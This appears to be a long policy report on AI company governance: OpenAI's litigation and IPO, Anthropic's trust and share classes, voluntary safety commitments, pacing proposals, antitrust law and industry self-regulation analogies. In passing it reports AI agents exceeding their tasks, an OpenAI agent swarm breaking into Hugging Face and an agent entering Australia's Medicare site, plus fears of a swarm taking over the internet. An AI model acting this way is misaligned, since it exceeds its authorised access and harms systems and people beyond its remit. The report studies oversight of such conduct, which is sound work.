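Musk, OpenAI's largest early donor, had sued it for abandoning its charitable purpose. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk vowed to appeal (PBS). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026), so his suit has so far left that question unanswered. Enforcement remains mainly with the attorneys general.

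OpenAI meanwhile filed confidentially for a public listing in June 2026, when investors valued it at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, saying safety made it "an ill-advised moment". He defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure" as preparation for a time when the company must make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

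Safety may not have been the only reason to wait. Ma also recalled a June report that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay, chiefly because of SpaceX's listing, after which SpaceX's shares rose and then fell sharply. By December OpenAI was aiming to list in the first half of 2027. It had also lowered its private fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors, but it would probably reduce the Foundation's percentage stake and make it easier for other shareholders to remove those directors.

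### Three dismissals in October 2026

The Foundation, the attorneys general and outside evaluators rely on OpenAI's employees to speak frankly. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what the three had done.

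Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

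These accounts do not settle who is right. A company that handles dangerous technology needs rules on confidential information, and a researcher can break them with good motives. But the researchers also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. They addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, but the public cannot replace most of those groups' members. California's agreement with OpenAI has no clause on dismissals or whistleblowers, though the attorney general could raise the case at a quarterly meeting.

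### Enforcers for all of humanity

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice has said that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". California's agreement with OpenAI focuses more on local interests. It lists the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, and OpenAI's first promise in it is to keep its headquarters there. If an attorney general sued OpenAI on behalf of people abroad, the company might threaten to leave the state, and the attorney general would then have to defend the lawsuit to local voters.

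Jennings has said that she would not hesitate to sue, and she and Bonta did more to preserve the nonprofit's control than its own board did. They became the main public enforcers of OpenAI's mission because the company was registered in one of their states and rented offices in the other. The two states have about 40 million residents, roughly one in 200 of the people the mission is meant to benefit.

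## Does Anthropic's trust keep the company to its public purpose?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with no nonprofit parent. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elects most of its directors. The trustees own no shares, so they gain nothing when the company grows, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI stock. If all the trust's seats on the board are filled, the directors it elects can outvote Anthropic's founders there. But the founders and employees together can apparently overrule the trust.

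### The design of 2023

Public-benefit corporation law lets directors put the public ahead of profit, but shareholders still elect them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a remedy for this weakness. If people without a financial stake choose the directors, directors need not fear losing their seats for holding back a lucrative model.

Most trusts exist for particular people. If a grandmother leaves money in trust for her grandchildren and the trustee gambles it away, the grandchildren can go to court. The LTBT is instead a "purpose trust", which trustees manage for an aim, as Anthropic's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Its aim is to make Anthropic balance profit with its public purpose of building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.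 Members of the public do not have the grandchildren's right to sue.

The trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic put it when the national security expert Richard Fontaine joined. Shareholders and governments have no vote. Consultation is weaker than a veto, but trustees who want a good working relationship with the company may avoid candidates it dislikes.

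The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised set amounts of money. It also receives advance notice of certain major decisions. Before the company's shares went on public sale, these included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares, according to the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

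The lawyers also described a "failsafe" under which a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The next day Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion in all. The price valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, so the buyers received roughly 6% of it. They received almost no control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, divides the company's stock into five classes:

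- Class A is the stock that the public can buy. Each share carries one vote.
- Class N has the same financial rights as Class A but normally no vote. Its holders are mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google.
- Class T is a single share that belongs to the trust. It elects and removes a majority of the directors, but has no financial value and no vote on general shareholder matters.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company set up by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose.
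- Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders. It has no financial value and carries votes only on certain limited matters.

Class F shares separate the founders' votes from their wealth. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If they keep the pledge, the seven founders' combined stake will fall from about 9% of the company to about 2%, but they will still have 50.1% of the general votes, however many new shares Anthropic sells. Anthropic warns Class A investors in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

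Employees' votes matter most for the trust's survival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. On that reading, control of the company works as follows:

| Question | Who decides? |
|---|---|
| Who fills most of the board's seats? | The trust, through Class T |
| Who fills the other seats? | The founders, through Class F |
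| Who wins other shareholder votes? | The founders, through Class F |
| Does a model go on sale? | Managers, under the board's supervision |
| Who becomes a trustee? | The current trustees, after consulting Anthropic |
| Who can overrule the trust? | The founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |

Public investors gain influence when the founders are deadlocked. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if one founder had left and the other six were divided three against three, the Class A shareholders would decide the matter.

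The founders also have influence beyond Class F. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of two charities under agreements that they cannot revoke. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, sits on the board committee for nominations and governance. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that work, but exempts a company when one holder controls the election of its board. At Anthropic, that holder is the trust, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The trust's independence from management has therefore made it easier for a manager to sit on the committee.

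### Can anyone overrule the trust?

The failsafe drew criticism because Anthropic had not published its terms. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that outsiders could not tell how easily. It added that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

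Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, part of a reference site that uses AI to check its entries, gives one threshold for amending the trust's provisions as 75% of the voting power until November 2025, excluding non-voting preferred stock. A second route required majorities of founders' and preferred stock. In the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust. Class T stock could be converted into common stock only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. loops inferred that the override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

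Anthropic published that agreement on 26 October as an exhibit to the prospectus, together with its agreement with the founders. This largely answers the complaint about secrecy, although the company blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts in the same filing. The critics were right that others can overrule the trust, but they worried about shareholders in general, while Mowshowitz reads the power as belonging to the founders and employees. He gives no percentages for either group in his opening summary. Outside investors do not seem able to overrule the trust by themselves, since Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting stock and Class A has less than half of the general votes.

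Ordinary company law also gives the trust some protection. With Class F shares, the founders could win a shareholder vote to change the charter, but the board would normally have to propose the change first. A board majority loyal to the trust could, for example, refuse to propose that Anthropic give up its PBC status.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. If it passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. But those provisions give the board wide discretion, and the new owner could choose most of its members.

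### Three directors and four trustees

The trust's main power is appointing directors, and it has been slow to make some appointments. In April 2026 it named Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, to the board. It had already appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the software executive Jay Kreps, and loops inferred by elimination that it had also appointed Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had then filled four of the seven seats. Kreps resigned about five weeks after Narasimhan's appointment, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October.

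The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had therefore lost its working majority by leaving a seat empty. In the prospectus, the company promises the trust "a majority of the authorized members" of the board, wording that fits this situation because it counts empty seats.

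The trust had an empty seat of its own in late October. Its four members were these:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, an economist, chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, also belongs to a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

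Bernanke was appointed in July (Anthropic, 2026) and Stubbs in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, was no longer a member. Shah had praised his experience of international affairs in Anthropic's announcement of his appointment. Members serve one-year terms, so the trust's membership can change quickly.

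Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the company wants trustees to have, ahead of national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. Mowshowitz therefore sees the trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety. The trustees' lack of safety expertise may matter less if they can hire or consult experts, but they still have to recognise when a director is being too trusting about a technical risk.

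All four trustees built their careers in American institutions, although the trust's purpose concerns humanity as a whole. People in other countries cannot nominate or remove trustees.

### If the trust's directors wanted to withdraw a model

Suppose the model that might help criminals shut down hospital networks is already on sale. It earns Anthropic $2 billion a month, more than a third of the company's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The trust's directors want to withdraw it for repairs, while the founders think blocking suspicious users would be enough.

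The trustees cannot withdraw the model themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says instead that the trust can stop company decisions. Under the prospectus, the trustees can give advice but otherwise depend on the directors they have chosen.

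Those directors must first learn of the danger. Narasimhan and Liddell were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee in October, so they would be well placed to ask about it. They would still rely on managers for much of their information.

If the trust has filled all four of its seats and its directors agree, they win the vote four to three. If one seat is empty, the vote is tied three to three. Under the charter that applied before the share sale, Dario Amodei could then have broken the tie and kept the model on sale. To prevent that, the trust would have needed to appoint a fourth director before the meeting, which it could do without asking the founders.

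After the board votes to withdraw the model, the founders' 50.1% is of little direct use, because normally only the trust can remove its directors. The founders might persuade one of its four directors to change sides, but the trust could replace that person. If Amodei refused to carry out the decision, the board could dismiss him as chief executive, though the founders could keep him on as a director. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 but gave way when most of the staff threatened to leave.

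Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave en masse, as OpenAI's staff did, but they also have formal votes, which the founders could ask them to use to help overrule the trust. Many employees own shares and would lose money if the model stayed off the market, though some joined because of the company's concern for safety and might support the trust. Anyone who left for a competitor would forfeit their Class E stock, so a mass departure like the one threatened at OpenAI would leave the founders without some of the votes they needed.

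So the trust should prevail if the employees refuse to help the founders, but it would probably lose if enough of them sided with the founders. Speed might also matter, because the board can order a withdrawal in a day, while organising a vote to overrule the trust would presumably take longer. That could leave enough time for the repair.

Business partners could apply pressure without voting. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract, and losing $2 billion a month could make such targets harder to reach. Anthropic is in a stronger position than OpenAI was in 2023, since by Mowshowitz's account it had $131 billion on hand even before the share sale. But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power and needs revenue to pay for it.

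The same rules would also let the trust's four directors keep the model on sale if the founders wanted to withdraw it and those directors thought the danger was exaggerated. The trust makes the board more independent of the founders, which improves safety only when the trust's directors judge the risk better than the founders do.

### Investors and founders

Anthropic's case for the whole structure depends on limiting investors' influence. Its prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they say they held back a model at a substantial cost in revenue, which is some evidence for this. The trust then serves as a check on the founders. When he joined, Bernanke said Anthropic's structure was an attempt to ensure that AI's long-run benefits "far outweigh the risks".

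The company also reports to the public more than Delaware requires. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress under five headings and ends with a commentary by the trustees. Anthropic plans to publish a report like this every year. Daniela Amodei wrote in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take that progress on faith, but readers still have to trust the company a good deal, because it defined success and wrote the assessment itself. The trustees' commentary could become a useful warning if they were willing to use it to disagree with the company.

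Legal scholars doubted the design before the founders' special share became public. In June, Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reported the criticism that Anthropic was about to sell investors a safety mission that Wall Street could veto. The prospectus weakens this objection considerably, because investors cannot outvote the founders or choose the trust's directors. Wall Street could still have indirect influence through employees who own stock. They can now see every day what a safety decision costs them, and their votes could help the founders overrule the trust.

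*Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast with the governance scholar Roberto Tallarita, presents the arrangement as an experiment in corporate governance. The best argument for the override is that the arrangement is experimental. Trustees choose their own successors, so without an override nobody could correct a trust that had become careless or eccentric. But the founders have a central part in the override, and they are the people the trust most needs to restrain while they run the company. An outside body, such as a court or a regulator, could correct a bad trust without giving the founders this advantage.

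### When the founders leave

The founders' control ends when Class F disappears, which happens once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. This would slow down anyone who buys shares to take over the board.

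Class T has no expiry date, so the trust would become the most powerful body in the company. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on. Its trustees would choose most of the directors of a company now worth $1.5 trillion, with no founders to oppose them, and would be elected only by each other.

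## Can the AI companies govern themselves by agreement?

If a board holds back its company's model, as the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust could, it cannot stop a rival from taking the customers. An agreement among the companies could remove that disadvantage. In public agreements so far, the companies have promised to write safety policies, share some information and have their controls audited. None of these agreements limits how fast a company may develop AI or sets a penalty for breaking it.

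### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A two-company game with invented numbers illustrates this pressure.

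Companies A and B share a market that yields $20 billion in profit a year. If they move at the same speed, each gets half. If one races while the other takes time for safety work, the racer gets $16 billion and the other $4 billion. Each company that races also adds to the risk of an accident, which would bring lawsuits and bans on both. That risk costs each of them $3 billion a year on average per racer. Their yearly results, in billions of dollars, are then:

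| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 1, B gets 13 |
| **A races** | A gets 13, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Whatever B does, A earns $3 billion more by racing (13 instead of 10, or 4 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get $4 billion each, when they could have had $10 billion each if neither had raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

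Suppose A and B agree to slow down, and an inspector who catches half of all breaches can impose a fine of $8 billion. The fine costs a company that cheats $4 billion on average, more than the $3 billion it gains by cheating, so both companies do better by keeping the agreement. If the inspector catches only a quarter of breaches, the average cost falls to $2 billion and cheating becomes profitable again. The fine would then have to exceed $12 billion to deter cheating.

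The companies might keep to an agreement without fines if they could see each other's breaches quickly. If A cheated and B went back to racing the next year, A would gain $3 billion once and then lose $6 billion every year. But the threat of renewed racing is weaker when AI helps to build its own successors, because a year's lead might put A too far ahead for B's response to matter.

The table also leaves out the public. People outside the two companies would suffer much of the damage from an accident, so the speed that suits A and B best may still be too fast for everyone else.

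### What the companies have signed

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum funds safety research and publishes advice on testing. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. That could help one company fix a weakness that another has found, but the forum was not set up to inspect its members or punish them.

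The companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, later 20, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which required each to publish a safety policy by February 2025. The policy had to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable. Each company promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

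In its 2025 review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluator METR counted 12 companies that had published such policies. xAI had released only a draft by the February deadline and then missed its own deadline for the final version. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring them.

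Companies' earlier promises to the White House, made in 2023, had a similarly mixed record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders had no way to check.

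Companies found the promise to stop the hardest to keep alone. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an unconditional promise to halt training if its safeguards were not ready. Both changes fit the incentives in the table, where a company that slows down while its rival races gets $1 billion.

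### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page accord at the White House. The executives were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text, which gives each company four duties:

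1. Monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, and make sure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that any problems are fixed.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and oversee the work.

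The first duty addresses what went wrong when OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare website, and an outside auditor might have found the breach sooner. But none of the four duties would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The company also picks the auditor, which reports to a committee of the company's board.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The article notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. The accord leaves room for turning the steps into law "over time". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump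 on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

In terms of the two-company game, the accord may improve detection a little, but it sets no fine or speed limit, so a company could meet all four duties and still race as fast as it liked.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published two weeks before the accord, Amodei asked for more than the accord provides. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was that the swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had given it. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that even one or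 two extra years, spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

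Support came within hours. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the idea, but none of the three helped to work out the details, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Endorsing a joint slowdown commits a company to nothing specific until someone proposes a date and a limit.

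In November, Amodei (2026) turned from agreements to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, sets a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and grants wider powers to pace development. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

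Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company wants rules that will protect it from competitors. Amodei's position gives some grounds for suspicion. A slower race tends to keep the leader in front, and Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares when its chief executive proposed to slow it.

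Other parts of the plan fit the charge less well. A company seeking protection would normally want one weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei instead wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm even when they comply with the law. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points but finds Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". A rule can serve both the public and the company that proposed it, so Amodei's motives matter less than who would set the limits and check compliance.

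Anthropic's prospectus is more cautious than the essays. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company will host embedded evaluators whatever others do, but the rest of pacing, including any slowdown, has to apply across the industry. In the prospectus, Anthropic also presents self-improving AI as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Amodei wrote in November that the company had also taken first steps towards following all five of his principles voluntarily, which it hopes to formalise.

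### Competition law

An agreement to slow down may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, has forbidden agreements in restraint of trade since 1890. Competitors who agree to release fewer products or delay them can owe customers three times their losses, and executives can go to prison in serious cases.

Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Courts have reason to be wary of safety as a justification. In 1969 the US government accused the large carmakers of using a joint research agreement on pollution controls to delay installing the controls, and the companies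 settled without admitting the charge.

Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint rests on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had written that OpenAI would not wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

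Any company may still lawfully slow down on its own, and competitors may generally exchange safety research or warnings about security threats. They may also lobby together for a law. The Justice Department can tell companies by letter, in advance, that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, but the letter does not bind private plaintiffs or the European Commission, which enforces its own competition rules. A statute that set a waiting period would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with each other.

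### Chemical companies without inspectors

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The US chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 by adopting Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. Every member had to sign up. Members reported on their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association neither required outside checks nor expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

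King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. They used the US government's register of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and line of business. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than companies that had stayed out. King and Lenox suspected that some firms were using membership as cover.

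Heavily polluting companies may differ from cleaner ones in ways that also slow their progress, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data up to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

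The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so the company gains from good advice on preventing it, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. For AI, this suggests that voluntary standards may work quite well against failures that embarrass a developer or drive away its customers, but badly against harm to people who have no dealings with the developer.

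### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other companies visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and give the plant a grade. The chief executives learn each other's grades at a private annual meeting.

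In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) concluded that INPO had transformed how the industry ran its plants. He drew on documents and interviews with people in the industry and at its government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from several per reactor each year around 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. But every operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. The NRC also tightened its own rules in the same years. The evidence that INPO improved safety is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution.

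Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that INPO's force came from the regulator, the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years, with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing report on its management, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

The two industry programmes and the White House accord differ most on these points:

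| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs? | Members of one trade association | Every US nuclear operator | Six US companies |
| Who checks? | The company itself | INPO and engineers from other plants | The company, and an auditor it picks |
| What does a breach cost? | Nothing in practice | Dearer insurance, disgrace among peers, trouble with the NRC | Nothing specified |
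| Who sees the results? | The trade association | Operators, but not the public | A committee of the company's board |

Nuclear operators have a financial reason to earn good INPO grades, because their joint insurer charges poorly rated plants more. US law also makes every operator contribute if an accident anywhere in the country exceeds the responsible company's own insurance, and that contribution can now exceed $100 million per reactor. After Three Mile Island, the companies feared that one more accident could close all their plants, which is why Rees called them hostages of each other.

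AI developers resemble nuclear plant operators in some respects. There are few frontier companies, and a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all. Embedded evaluators could do the work of INPO's visiting teams, provided they are allowed to report their findings to someone outside the company.

The largest difference is competition. In the 1980s most US electricity companies had a regional monopoly and could usually pass the cost of safety on to their customers. A company that closed a plant for repairs did not lose those customers to a competitor. If no customers moved in the two-company game, a company that raced alone would earn $7 billion instead of $10 billion, because it would add to the risk of an accident and win no business. It would therefore lose money by cheating even without a fine. AI companies compete for the same customers, investors and researchers, so they would need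 heavy penalties, and they have no equivalent of the NRC to back up an agreement.

INPO's authority also ends at the US border. In 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. It sends similar teams to plants around the world, but the force of its recommendations depends on how far each country's regulator is willing to back them.

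## What goes wrong as organisations grow?

A body that applied AI rules in every country would need a large staff, many member states and a steady income, and each brings its own dangers. Social scientists have studied such dangers for more than a century, mostly in companies, political parties and UN agencies. Founders can guard against some of them in advance.

### Orders that fade on the way down

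The director of an inspectorate cannot visit every site and must rely on others to pass on instructions. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modelled how this limits the size of a company. Suppose a fraction a of the director's intent survives each step down the hierarchy, because subordinates misunderstand some of it and have aims of their own. An organisation with n levels has n − 1 steps from top to bottom, so the share that reaches the front line is a^(n−1). If a is 0.9, the share is 0.9^5, or 59%, with six levels and less than half with eight.

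More staff usually means more levels. In a model where every manager supervises five people, six levels give 3,125 front-line workers, who do as much useful work as 1,845 perfectly directed ones. A seventh level multiplies the front line by five but its useful work by only 4.5. Pay in the model rises with rank, so at some size another level costs more than it adds. Information can also be slow to move up the levels, as it was inside the Australian government after OpenAI reported the Medicare breach.

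The value of 0.9 is illustrative, and nobody has measured it for a body of this kind. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, simulated hierarchies in which the quality of communication between levels changes over time. They concluded that every hierarchy eventually becomes permanently uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. A simulation can only work out the consequences of its own assumptions, so it is limited support for such a broad conclusion. Canbäck (2002), in the thesis *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, observed that no American company at the time had more than ten levels. This is consistent with a limit, but companies may have had other reasons not to add levels.

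One remedy is to remove levels. If each manager supervised 15 people instead of five, four levels would be enough for 3,375 front-line workers, and 73% of the director's intent would reach them. But a manager with 15 subordinates has less time for each, so *a* may fall. The flatter structure does better as long as *a* stays above about 0.84.

Surprise checks are another remedy. Calvo and a co-author showed that the number of levels does not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when somebody is monitoring them. Their result is about workers who slack when nobody is looking, but an inspector who has misunderstood the instructions will go on misapplying them however unpredictable the checks are.

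### One refusal among 193

Each new member makes it harder for an organisation to act if all its members must agree. If each member independently agrees to a proposal with probability 0.99, all N members agree with probability 0.99^N. That gives an 82% chance of agreement with 20 members but only 14% with 193, the membership of the United Nations.

Unanimity is more common than the formula suggests because governments do not decide independently. They follow allies, trade favours and revise a draft until the doubters can accept it. But a government with a lasting reason to object will object again at the next meeting, so repeated attempts will fail.

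This has happened at the World Trade Organization (WTO). When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel rules first, and either side may appeal to the seven-seat Appellate Body. Members fill those seats by consensus, so one objection keeps a seat empty. The United States has objected for more than eight years. Howse, in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, noted that the Biden administration did not reverse the policy it inherited from Donald Trump. The Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019, and by January 2026 all seven seats were vacant, according to Kanth's *WTO* (2026), a report for the Third World Network.

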